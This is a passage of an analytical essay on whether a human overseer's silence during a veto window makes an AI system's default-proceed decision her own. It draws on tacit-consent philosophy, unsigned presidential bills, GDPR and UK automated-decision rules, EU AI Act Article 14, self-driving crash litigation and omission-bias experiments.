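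B1 meets all five conditions, but Ana may not have meant to consent. Simmons holds that consent must be intentional. Ana might want the pumping, see that she doesn't have to do anything, and put her phone away without meaning to communicate anything. Edward, in *Unintentional Consent*, reports a similar requirement from Joseph Raz, who thinks that people consent only if they believe that their behaviour will change what someone else is permitted to do and that observers will realise this. At a board meeting, everyone can see who is present and not objecting. But if the pump system doesn't record whether Ana opened the message, nobody can tell whether she agreed or never saw it, and she may know that.

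B2 also meets all five conditions, even though Ana would be glad if a colleague stopped the pump. Simmons says that members who are nervous about speaking to Jones, or who fear he won't give them a lift to the station, can still consent by staying silent. Ana's awkward conversation with her manager seems to be a similarly small obstacle. If he sacked engineers who vetoed his pumping, her silence would no longer count as consent.

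Ana can consent to the plan even if she dislikes it, since Simmons thinks people can consent insincerely, though not unintentionally. Edward agrees that consent doesn't require inner approval. If it did, someone who went along with a meeting to avoid being the odd one out would be free to skip it later because he had never liked the idea. So Ana can tacitly consent to the plan in both B1 and B2, even though Quinn thinks she floods the workshop in B1 and only allows the flood in B2.

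### Forty silences a day

Thirty seconds can be enough. Jones's board may have had about ten, which was enough because everyone was in the room and the question was about one date. A programmer who has just asked Devin for a small change and is looking at the screen is in much the same position. If the plan would change a dozen files, thirty seconds might let her read it but not work out what is wrong with it. If she is away from the screen, she doesn't meet the first condition.

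Forty plans spread over an eight-hour day arrive every twelve minutes on average, and with thirty-second veto windows the overseer has to be at her screen for each one. Half-hour windows, like Ana's, are easier to catch, but they overlap. Forty of them add up to twenty hours, so two or three would be open at any moment in the working day. If it takes five minutes to understand a proposal well enough to object to it, forty proposals would take three hours and twenty minutes. Few companies that buy an agent intend to have someone spend that long reviewing its plans.

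Simmons's conditions apply to one silence at a time, and each of an overseer's forty silences in a day might meet them. But if a chairman made forty announcements a day, pausing for objections after each, the board would soon stop listening. We could extend the fourth condition, that objecting be easy, to cover this, because objecting isn't easy if it takes half the day to find out whether there is anything to object to.

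The programmer's silence on each plan can't be dismissed on the grounds that she consented to all of them when she chose to use the agent. Leaving an agent running is no better a sign that its user agrees to every plan it makes than using a country's roads is a sign that a traveler consents to its government. John Locke thought that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or travels on its roads does tacitly consent to its government. Simmons replies that nearly any act can express consent under the right conventions, but Locke took these acts to express it whatever the person intended, which Simmons calls "a patent absurdity".

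Simmons waives his five conditions only if the person confirms that she meant her silence as consent. This exception could cover a programmer who read the plan with ten seconds left and was happy with it, but not one who found it when she came back from the kitchen, because she hadn't meant anything by her silence. If she then says the plan is fine, she is approving it after the event.

### The daydreaming board member

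Edward thinks people can consent without intending to. In his version of Simmons's board meeting example, Jones clearly announces the new date and asks for objections, but one member is daydreaming and hears none of it. Edward points out that it would be quite ordinary for someone to tell the member later, "If you did not object, you consented."

Simmons insists on intention partly to protect people from acquiring political obligations that they know nothing about. Edward suggests that they could be protected instead by the requirement that a person consents only if he is responsible for giving the sign of consent. The daydreamer is responsible, since he could have paid attention. On this view, Ana may have consented to the pumping in B3, but only if it was her own fault that she missed the message.

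Edward also argues that intentional consent can make unintentional consent possible. A new board member might sign a contract under which silence counts as consent to the chairman's proposals, whatever the silent member intends. Ana's company could put such a clause in her contract. But Edward allows that becoming bound to obey a government may be too serious to happen by accident, and someone who accepts his account could say the same about consenting to the flooding of a building.

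Edward may well be right that the daydreamer has to attend on Tuesday, since the daydreamer joined the board knowing how it worked and stands to lose only a morning. But nobody would say that he decided to move the meeting. If Tuesday turns out to be a bad choice, his colleagues won't ask him for his reasons, because he had none. So even if people can consent by accident, it doesn't follow that they can decide by accident.

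### Agreeing to someone else's decision

The board members who were listening didn't decide to move the meeting to Tuesday either; Jones did, and they went along with it. Simmons sees this as typical of consent. Consent is always to what someone else does, and its main purpose is to give that person a right to act, whereas a promise is about what the promiser will do. His examples include consenting to a daughter's marriage and to a friend's handling of one's finances. The daughter still decides to marry, and the friend still chooses the investments.

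Ana's consent is further from a decision than these, for two reasons. First, people can give a right to act only where they are normally free to act. If the company leaves the pump to Ana, she can permit its use, but she was never free to put water in the neighbour's workshop, so her silence can't permit that. Second, Simmons (1998) argues in *Consent* that consent binds only if its content is acceptable, and many agreements to harm other people would fail this test. Ana's silence may therefore mean that she can't complain afterwards that the company used the pump without asking her, but it settles nothing between the company and the neighbour.

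The other reason is that there may be no one else's decision for Ana to agree to. Jones chose Tuesday and could explain why. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves would deny that the pump system acts for reasons. If they are right, and Ana doesn't make the decision herself, then nobody decides that the workshop should flood, though people did decide to build the system and switch it on.

To make the decision her own, Ana has to consider this plan, including where the water will go, and come to a view about whether it should go ahead. Her view also has to control what happens, so that she would have vetoed the plan if she had thought it wrong. B1 can meet this standard, for example if Ana weighed the stores against the workshop and would have tapped "veto" if the stores had been empty. B2 does not meet it, because Ana decided only whether to face her manager.

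An overseer who lets all forty of the day's proposals through because the system is usually right has a view about the system but none about the proposals. She is like the person who lets a friend handle his finances. That can be sensible, and she may have made a real decision when she chose to rely on the system. But she would have to look up why it pumped towards the workshop and not into the car park.

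### Bills that presidents leave unsigned

American presidents have the same three options as Ana. Under Article I, section 7 of the *Constitution* (National Archives), a president can sign a bill, return it to Congress with his objections, or do neither. If he does neither within ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law "in like Manner as if he had signed it", unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented him from returning it, in which case it dies.

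Congress has some control over whether a president's silence enacts a bill or kills it. According to Roll Call's *As Congress leans on ‘pro formas,’ bills become law without Trump signature* (2026), the House and Senate now stay in session through their breaks by holding brief meetings every few days, partly so that a president can't kill a bill by ignoring it. A president can also be mistaken about what his silence will do. In *Memorandum of Disapproval of the Bill Waiving Enrollment Requirements* (1989), Bush wrote that he was withholding his signature from a resolution to prevent it from becoming law. The archive that publishes the memorandum notes that the resolution counts as law anyway. If the resolution is law, Bush failed to stop it, but it would be strange to call it his decision when he had said in writing that he meant to prevent it.

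Presidents have let bills become law without signing them since the 1850s, though a president who wants a law to take effect seems to gain nothing by this, since an unsigned law has the same legal force as a signed one. Grover Cleveland did it 283 times in his first term, but Roll Call found only nine cases in roughly the past half-century.

Cleveland gave his reasons in 1894, in his second term, when his own party passed a tariff bill that he thought too weak. They are in a letter to a congressman, printed on a newspaper page from that September in Georgia Historic Newspapers. He had hoped for a bill that he could "promptly and enthusiastically endorse", and he thought this one had provisions that no law should contain. But it was a great improvement on the existing tariffs, and a veto would have separated him from his party. So he let it become law without endorsing it, and added that he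 didn't wish to avoid any responsibility that he ought to bear for it as a Democrat.

Not everyone accepted this. The newspaper that printed the letter told its readers that he was throwing the responsibility onto Congress. Black Virginia's *Refused to Sign the Bill*, an item from the same week, presented the missing signature as a stinging rebuke to his party. Both papers understood that he had refused to sign the bill, but they drew different conclusions.

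Franklin Roosevelt faced a similar choice over a tax bill in May 1938, and explained it to a graduating class in West Virginia. Sturgiss (1938) reported in *President Leaves Arthurdale After Giving Tax Views* that Roosevelt said "many people will think I approve the abandonment of an important principle" if he signed the bill, and that a veto would also block its good parts. He took what he called the third course, for the first time in his presidency, and let the bill take effect at midnight without his approval.

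In October 1989, George H. W. Bush let a bill against flag burning become law without signing it. He told reporters that he withheld his signature to signal his belief that a constitutional amendment would protect the flag better (*Bush Allows Flag Law, Won't Sign It*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). In his formal statement, he said he suspected that the law wouldn't survive a challenge in court, and that the courts must decide (Bush 1989). He was a little like Ana in B2, who lets the plan through and leaves it to someone else to stop it, except that he announced what he was doing.

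A president can leave a bill unsigned for reasons unrelated to its merits. In July 2026 Donald Trump let a housing bill become law without his signature, and CBS News' *Bipartisan housing bill automatically becomes law after Trump refuses to sign it* quotes him as saying that he was protesting against the Senate's failure to pass an elections bill. A political scientist told Roll Call that he may have wanted to deny members of his own party the publicity of a signing ceremony. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the housing bill's main supporter in the Senate, criticised him for not signing it, even though it was already law.

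These cases are good evidence that people distinguish between a president letting a bill become law and making it his own. Withholding a signature would be pointless if nobody else drew that distinction. But they are weaker evidence about Ana, because presidents who leave a bill unsigned tend to explain themselves. Cleveland wrote a long letter and Roosevelt spoke on national radio, whereas Ana only puts down her phone. An unsigned law was also written and passed by Congress, so it has other authors.

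The presidents' silence expressed reservations because everyone knew they could have signed and hadn't. If the pump system has an "approve" button next to "veto", Ana's silence might express reservations in the same way. If it has only a "veto" button, silence is her only way of agreeing, so nobody can infer reservations from it. A company can therefore change what its engineers' silence expresses by adding an "approve" button, even though that button makes no difference to whether the pump starts.

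### Accepting a choice and making one

The philosopher John Christman holds that a person's values and commitments can be her own even if she never chose them and doesn't especially endorse them, as long as she wouldn't feel alienated from them if she reflected on them and on how she came to have them. Feeling alienated involves something like rejecting them as foreign to her, which is stronger than lacking enthusiasm. Christman is concerned with the commitments that shape a life, so it is a stretch to apply his test to half an hour's silence. But such an undemanding test is attractive for overseers, who can't deliberate about everything.

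By this test Ana's decision in B1 is her own, provided she could look back the next morning at what she did and why without wanting to disown it. In B2 it may or may not be. She might think she had been a coward and that this was typical of her, in which case the silence is her own even if she is ashamed of it. Or she might be appalled that fear of her manager had made her act out of character, in which case it is not. She wished at the time that a colleague would stop the pump, but that doesn't settle which of these is true.

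But people can be at ease with things they had no part in. Suppose that in B3 Ana learns in the morning that the pump ran while she was asleep after a double shift. She thinks this was right and doesn't mind how it came about. She isn't alienated from what happened, but she didn't decide it. Leo, the courier, might be just as content. Christman's defenders can answer that the test applies only to choices a person actually made. That seems right, but then we need to know whether Ana's silence was a choice before we can use the test, and for a programmer with forty plans a day that is hard to tell.

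Overseers may also get used to anything. After a year of letting proposals through, Ana might feel no discomfort about plans that would have horrified her when she started. Christman's test partly guards against this because it requires her to reflect on how she came to accept such plans, but if her standards have slipped, she may not see anything wrong with how that happened.

The rival view is that owning a decision requires a positive act of judgement. Susienka holds that someone who passes on an AI's conclusion without endorsing it as her own isn't acting as a moral agent. By this standard Ana owns the decision in B1 if she judged that the pump should run, even though she didn't tap anything. In B2 she doesn't own it, because she never endorsed the plan and hoped it would fail. But she does own her decision to keep quiet, and she may have to answer for the flood.

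Susienka would probably not be satisfied with B1, however. She thinks the person affected deserves to have someone make the decision and tell him about it, and Ana never spoke to the neighbour. Approving the plan, as in A, wouldn't have put that right.

The best objection to requiring a positive judgement is that an overseer could avoid owning any decision by deliberately not forming an opinion. If Ana opens each message, looks away before she has a view and lets the plan run, the requirement implies that none of the decisions are hers. One reply is that she is still to blame, even though she isn't the author of the decisions, because forming a view is her job. This reply works only if we distinguish authorship from answerability. Otherwise, an overseer could avoid answering for a plan by not thinking about it.

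The requirement also seems too strict for experienced people. After ten years, Ana might dismiss a routine proposal in two seconds without consciously judging anything, and it would be odd to say that the decision wasn't hers. A defender of the requirement could reply that her judgement is built into the habit, and that she could give her reasons if asked. But an overseer who has stopped reading can also make up reasons when asked, so we would need to know whether Ana's habit still responds to what is in the proposals. One test is whether an unusual proposal makes her stop.

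If ownership takes judgement, an opt-in design doesn't guarantee ownership. Susienka doubts that it is enough for human experts to check an AI's conclusions and sign them off. She thinks that people who could override an AI would seldom do so, and cites evidence that practitioners rely heavily on an AI's recommendations even when they know its limitations. An engineer may tap "approve" on her fortieth proposal of the day without judging it, while Ana in B1 may have thought hard about the plan before putting her phone away. The law may still treat the tap and the silence differently, but the tap alone doesn't make the decision more the engineer's own.

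Susienka also thinks that people lose something themselves when they stop making such judgements. A judge who has to apply a harsh sentencing law to the person in front of her has a reason to ask whether the law is good, and she may stop asking if she only lets an AI's result stand. On a smaller scale, if Ana has to decide whether to send water onto the neighbour's land every time the river rises, she will probably start to wonder why the company has nowhere else to put it. She could stop wondering if she only lets the AI's decisions stand.

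## Does the law treat an unvetoed AI decision as a human one?

Not vetoing an AI's decision can count as human involvement for one legal purpose and not for another. In data protection law, the question is whether a decision about someone was automated. Under the EU's AI Act, it is whether a human could have stopped the system. After an accident, a court has to decide who was at fault. Lawyers rarely need to know whether the overseer made the decision her own.

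### A loan refused at five o'clock

The rule closest to the question is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It doesn't help Ana's neighbour, because the pump system used water levels, not data about him.

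Suppose an AI system at a bank assesses loan applications. Each morning it sends Marta, a loan officer, a list of the applications it will refuse at five o'clock unless she vetoes the refusal. Tom's application is on the list, Marta stays silent, and the bank turns him down.

The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application "without any human intervention" as an example of a decision based solely on automated processing. Whether Marta intervened seems to depend on what she did before five. If she never opened the list, no human considered Tom's case. If she read his file, agreed with the AI and did nothing, a human did consider it, though the refusal would still have gone out if she had been on holiday.

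The GDPR doesn't define what makes a decision "solely" automated. The EU's data protection regulators take it to mean that no human is involved in the decision, and they don't accept token involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any influence on the result, the regulators treat the decision as solely automated.

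This does not require Marta to press a button, so she seems to pass if she reads the file carefully and agrees with the AI. The case is less clear if she thinks Tom deserves the loan but stays silent to avoid an argument with her manager. She has the authority and has considered the data, but her judgement has no influence on the result.

The GDPR leaves open whether Marta can turn an automated decision into a human one by failing to object, but it is much clearer about Tom's silence. A bank may make solely automated decisions if the applicant has given explicit consent, and the preamble rules out silence as consent. So Tom can't legally agree to an automated decision by failing to object, whatever moral force tacit consent has.

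The bank has a reason to say that Marta's silence counts as human involvement. If the decision was solely automated, it was unlawful unless Tom had explicitly consented, a law authorised it, or it was necessary for a contract with him. Even where consent or a contract makes the decision lawful, Tom can demand human intervention, give his point of view and contest the decision. Marta's veto window gives him none of this, because it closes before he has heard about the refusal. If her silence does count, he loses these protections because she could have vetoed the refusal, even though she didn't.

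### When a credit score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). The case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman, OQ, after the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

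The score was therefore a decision even though the lender was free to ignore it. Marta's AI goes further than SCHUFA's score, because its refusals take effect unless someone stops them. If nearly every refusal on the morning list goes out, it is natural to say that the AI decides in the morning and that its decision merely takes effect at five o'clock.

There are two reasons to be careful with this argument. First, the judges were worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant might be unable to get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but didn't grant or refuse loans, while the bank refused the loan but generally couldn't explain the score. Marta's bank runs its own system, so that problem doesn't arise. Second, nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated, so the judgment doesn't settle how much human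 review would have been enough.

The phrase "almost all cases" is also hard to apply to an overseer. Suppose the AI proposes 1,000 refusals a month and Marta vetoes five. She may be reading none of them and vetoing only when an applicant rings to complain, or the AI may make one mistake in 200 and she may catch every one. The bank would record the same veto rate either way. A low veto rate shows that the AI's proposals usually settle the outcome, which mattered to the CJEU, but not whether anyone considered each case, which matters to the regulators.

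The stakes in these cases can be small. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a later CJEU judgment, describes an Austrian woman whose phone company refused her a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The judgment concerned Article 22 and the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Tom can ask for that information if his refusal was automated, but he can't claim it under that provision if the refusal was Marta's, even though she never gave a reason of her own.

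### Britain's two tests

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with new rules that took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Being solely automated has fewer legal consequences than it does in the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, describes a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, 2026). A British bank could usually let its AI refuse Tom without involving Marta, unless it used sensitive data such as his health records. But it would have to tell him about the decision, let him contest it, and give him access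 to a human who could intervene.

Parliament chose a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process has no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A veto window is such an opportunity even if nobody uses it, unless it is too short to be one. So if Marta worked for an intelligence service and slept through the day, the decisions on her list still wouldn't be entirely automated.

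Both tests are in the same section of the Act, which is a good argument that they mean different things. If an opportunity to intervene were enough at a bank, Parliament could have used the same words there. This suggests that Marta's unused veto doesn't count as involvement if she never opened the list, but it doesn't settle whether reading the file and staying silent is enough.

Police forces can also withhold the usual safeguards, for example to protect an investigation, if they reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. The human then comes in after the machine has acted, as at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

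The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the most detailed official account of meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (ADM). It says the human should assess the decision before it takes effect, be able and authorised to change it, understand the system's limitations, and take account of the data behind the decision. An HR manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data and then issues a warning is meaningfully involved, but someone who only designed the system is not.

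Marta could do all of that without touching a button. But the ICO also wants her involvement to be "active" and wants the bank to record how she was involved. A log showing that she opened the list at 9:10 doesn't show that she assessed Tom's case. The easiest way to get a better record would be to have her click something as she finished each file, and the bank might as well make that click an approval.

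The ICO applies its criteria to each decision separately, so spot checks aren't enough. If Marta reads only twenty of the day's fifty files, the other thirty refusals are solely automated, even though she could have stopped them with the same button. The bank can't know in advance how many files she will read, so it would be wise to prepare the safeguards for all fifty applicants.

The bank might argue that its managers made all fifty decisions when they set the timer. The ICO accepts a version of this argument for simple rules. For example, if a shop decides which payment cards it takes and its system rejects the others, a human made the decision to reject them. The rule "go ahead if nobody answers" is a human rule of this sort, but the assessment of Tom's finances isn't.

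In the ICO's closest example to Marta's case, a bank's system sets credit limits and nobody reviews a case unless the customer challenges the outcome. The ICO says that this lacks meaningful human involvement. But in that example, the review happens only after the decision and only if the customer prompts it. None of the chapter's examples involves a decision that waits for an employee to object and goes ahead if the employee doesn't.

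The guidance may still change. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO still presented the guidance as a draft in June. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The ICO (2026) has also promised guidance on agentic AI during 2026/27, which would be an obvious place to explain how to treat an overseer's silence. Ministers could settle the matter sooner, since the Act lets them specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases do and don't involve a human meaningfully.

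### A power to stop and a duty to confirm

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of AI systems, and its rules on human oversight apply to those it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for assessing people's creditworthiness, but probably not a pump that protects one company's stores. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the oversight rules as of July 2026, contains both a veto rule and an opt-in rule.

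The veto rule in Article 14(4) requires that the people who oversee a system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. A default-proceed design can meet this requirement, because the rule doesn't require overseers to approve anything. They must also be able to understand the system's limitations and be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

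The power to veto must be real, since Article 14(1) requires that humans can oversee the system "effectively". A one-second veto window would surely fail, but the Act sets no minimum length. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, so the same window could be lawful for one system and too short for another.

The opt-in rule, Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is the reverse of Sartorio's chemical plant case, because one reviewer's silence stops the process and cannot lead to a wrongful arrest.

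Police, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are among the authorities most likely to use face recognition and to detain someone because of it. The general requirements still apply to them, including that a person must be able to stop the system.

Neither rule is in force yet for high-risk systems. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery.

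Once the rules apply, Marta's bank could comply with Article 14(4) and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. A working veto button, a trained loan officer and an eight-hour window would do much to meet the oversight rule. But if Marta spent those eight hours on other work, the refusals would still be solely automated.

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that neither Article 22 nor Article 14 properly accounts for the different ways companies can involve humans. They borrow a model from computer science, the oracle machine, which can pause to question an outside source, in their version a human. A question is "real" only if different answers could lead the machine to different outputs, and stopping the machine doesn't count as an output. An overseer who can only veto is therefore never asked a real question, and they call her role "trivial monitoring".

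Their example is a route planner. If the planner offers one route and the driver can only take it or ignore it, she is monitoring trivially. If it offers several and she picks one, she completes the calculation. On this model, Marta's role is equally trivial whether she can veto refusals or must approve them. She does more if she can edit a proposal, for example by offering Tom a smaller loan.

A yes or no contributes little to a plan, but it matters a great deal to Tom whether anyone can stop him from being refused. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a human who can only stop a system may still have a crucial safety role. The model measures her influence on what the AI produces, not her influence on what happens to Tom.

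### Permits that officials grant by not answering

In some areas the law already deliberately treats silence as a decision. Under Article 13(4) of the EU's Services Directive of 2006, if a business applies for authorisation to provide a service and the authority doesn't respond in time, the authorisation is "deemed" granted. The authority must set a reasonable period and publish it in advance, and the period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. The authority can extend it once if the case is complex.

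These conditions resemble some of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, especially the definite period and the known deadline. But no official has to have read the application, so an applicant can get a permit because his file was lost. When a permit is "deemed" granted, the law gives the applicant the same permit he would have had if an official had approved it, even though none did, so that the authority bears the consequences of its own delay.

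The directive also lets countries make exceptions to approval by silence for overriding reasons of public interest, including the legitimate interests of third parties. Approval by silence suits cases where the person waiting for an answer is the one who would suffer from not getting it. A proposal to flood a neighbour's workshop is poorly suited to it, because the neighbour has no part in the exchange between the company and its AI.

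The rules give quite different results for an overseer who reads a proposal and one who never sees it.

| Rule | She reads it and stays silent | She never sees it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | open, but probably not solely automated if she really reviewed the case | solely automated |
| UK rules for most organisations | open, and a record of her review would help | solely automated |
| UK rules for the intelligence services | not entirely automated | not entirely automated |
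| AI Act, Article 14(4) | allowed, if she could effectively stop the system | doubtful, if the design made it likely that she would miss it |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | nobody may act on it | nobody may act on it |
| Services Directive, Article 13(4), for an official | permit granted | permit granted |

### The safety driver in Tempe

When someone is hurt, a court has to consider what the human did wrong. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the car made a mistake. Htin writes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that the system failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, while lawyers and the public focused on the driver, who had been streaming a television show. Uber settled with the family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with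 negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez's failure was an omission, since she didn't watch the road or brake. But the offences describe what a person brings about. In Arizona, negligent homicide means causing a death through criminal negligence, and endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury. The convention about drivers that Woollard points to makes it easy to describe someone behind a steering wheel in these terms. Because she pleaded guilty to endangerment, no jury had to decide whether a person whose car drives itself causes a death by looking away.

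Ana would be harder to charge in this way, because people don't usually say that a duty engineer drives a pump. If someone had died in the workshop, prosecutors would probably have to show that her job gave her a duty to veto the plan, just as the court in *Rex v Pittwood* found that the gatekeeper's job gave him a duty to act. In another respect her position is worse than Vasquez's. Vasquez had no warning from the Uber car and had to notice the danger herself, while Ana had a message saying what would happen and when.

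Htin calls Vasquez a "liability sponge", which is close to Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. He objects that the law requires a human to be present without making sure she can do the job. People are bad at staying attentive to a system that nearly always works, yet the law relies on their attention at the moment the system fails.

### How a jury divided the fault

A Florida case ended differently for the company. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. When he bent down to look for his dropped phone, the car went through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

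McGee settled with the victims' side before the trial. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. CBT News reports that in August 2025 a federal jury held Tesla 33% responsible, leaving most of the fault with McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million.

McGee contributed to the crash both by acting and by failing to act. He took his eyes off the road and didn't brake, but Tesla also stressed that he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The jury's percentage covers all of his fault, so it doesn't separate his fault for pressing the accelerator from his fault for not braking. The distinction between act and omission matters less when fault is divided this way, because a court can hold a careless overseer mostly responsible and still make the company pay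 for its share.

The case against Tesla was also partly about omissions. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have done more to keep drivers from misusing Autopilot, so each side could accuse the other of failing to prevent the crash. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes the business group's brief supporting Tesla, which objects to a duty on carmakers to adopt "non-standard automotive features".

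Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla has no legal basis when the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The reduced punitive damages would be about $128 million, based on Tesla's share of the compensation.

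### What a careful overseer would have done

If Ana's neighbour sues, he will probably sue her company, since employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work. The company's own pump moved the water, so he may only need to show that someone there was careless, not whether Ana acted or merely failed to act.

American courts often test for negligence with Judge Learned Hand's formula. A person is negligent if she skips a precaution whose burden is less than the expected loss, which is the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose it costs the company £5 of Ana's time to check a proposal properly, and one proposal in 200 would cause £20,000 of damage to a neighbour. The expected loss per proposal is £100, so she should check every one. If only one in 10,000 would cause such damage, the expected loss is £2, and leaving the proposals unread is not negligent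 under the formula.

By this formula, the more reliable the AI is, the more reasonable it is for the overseer to stop reading its proposals. A court using the formula would not expect her to use the veto window for routine ones. But if the system flags any plan that would send water onto someone else's land, P is close to one for the flagged plans, and ignoring a flag is plainly negligent.

The formula works less well when a human can't check the AI's work with reasonable effort. Htin's example is a hospital system that detects tumours from patterns too subtle for doctors to see. The burden of verifying its output is practically infinite, so a doctor who doesn't veto it is never negligent. Htin thinks the law should look at the earlier conduct of the companies that built and installed the system. A hospital or employer would be negligent if it put a human in charge without designing the job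 around what humans can do. A developer whose system caused a harm that nobody could explain would have to show that it had followed recognised safety standards.

In the pump case, this would shift attention from Ana's silence at 16:30 to whether anyone had thought of adding the flag. A programmer could have added it in perhaps a day. Without it, Ana would have to check every proposal herself.

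## How do people judge an overseer who did not object?

A jury that heard about B1, in which Ana wanted the pumping and stayed silent, would probably judge her less harshly than a different jury that heard about case A, in which she approved it. Psychologists have often found that people judge a harmful omission less harshly than an equally harmful act, even when the aim is the same. They call this omission bias, although they disagree about whether it is a bias. Most of their experiments don't involve AI, but in some, people let a bad outcome happen by not objecting or by letting a timer run out.

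### The tennis player who kept quiet

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students to judge John, a club tennis player who will face the champion Ivan Lendl in a final. At dinner the night before, John knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the dressing. In another, Lendl orders it himself and John says nothing, though a warning would have stopped him. Either way, Lendl gets a stomach ache and John wins. The students saw the endings side by side and rated John from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100.

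Of the 57 students, 37 rated John's silence as less bad than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or keeps quiet, and either way the wrong driver is fined. 39 students judged the witness who kept quiet less harshly than the one who lied. Among those who made a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points. As imagined jurors, 34 students would have made John pay Lendl more for recommending the dressing than for saying nothing, and 14 would have made him pay the same.

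John's silence is quite like Ana's in B1, since someone else has already settled on the harmful course, and John wants it to continue and could easily stop it. But he might be less determined if he keeps quiet than if he recommends the dressing. So in a second experiment, with 36 students, John is about to recommend it. In one ending he does, and in the other Lendl orders it before he can speak. Of the 33 students who thought John's intention was the same in both endings, only 10 judged recommending the dressing to be worse, and none judged silence to be worse. The researchers also changed how they asked the question and left out what happened to Lendl, so the clearer intention may not explain the whole drop from the first experiment. Still, if a colleague had seen Ana about to tap "approve" when she realised she didn't need to, many people would probably judge her as they would in A.

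Spranca and colleagues also looked for the reasons behind these judgements. In one of their stories, a soldier wants to miss a radio message that would send him on a difficult mission. In one ending, the antenna points the wrong way and he leaves it. In another, he is standing where he blocks the antenna and doesn't move. Both are omissions, but 14 of 27 students thought standing in the way was worse, and none thought it was better. If he had been somewhere else, the message would still have failed to arrive in the first ending but would have got through in the second. So about half the students reasoned much as someone applying the absence test would. Fewer of them cared how many ways there were of bringing about the harm, which is Bennett's measure, and in a follow-up with 20 students hardly anyone did.

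Under a default-proceed design, every overseer who stays silent can make the first soldier's excuse. Ana in B1, for example, could say that the pump would have started even if she had been asleep. Spranca and colleagues think this is a bad excuse because their characters were present and knew what they could do, and the same was true of Ana.

One criticism of these experiments was that the students could compare the endings, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated the first experiment with 313 Americans online, each of whom read only one ending of each story. They still rated the act as more immoral than the silence, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the story about the witness. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who read about John's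 recommendation would judge him more harshly than a randomly chosen person who read about his silence about 62% of the time.

The participants also thought that the silent characters intended the harm less, although the stories gave them the same motives. That is a reasonable guess in everyday life, and people may well make it about overseers. The participants expected the silent characters to regret their behaviour more, whereas earlier research had found that people expect more regret after acting. Everyone read the tennis story first, which may have affected how they read the other one.

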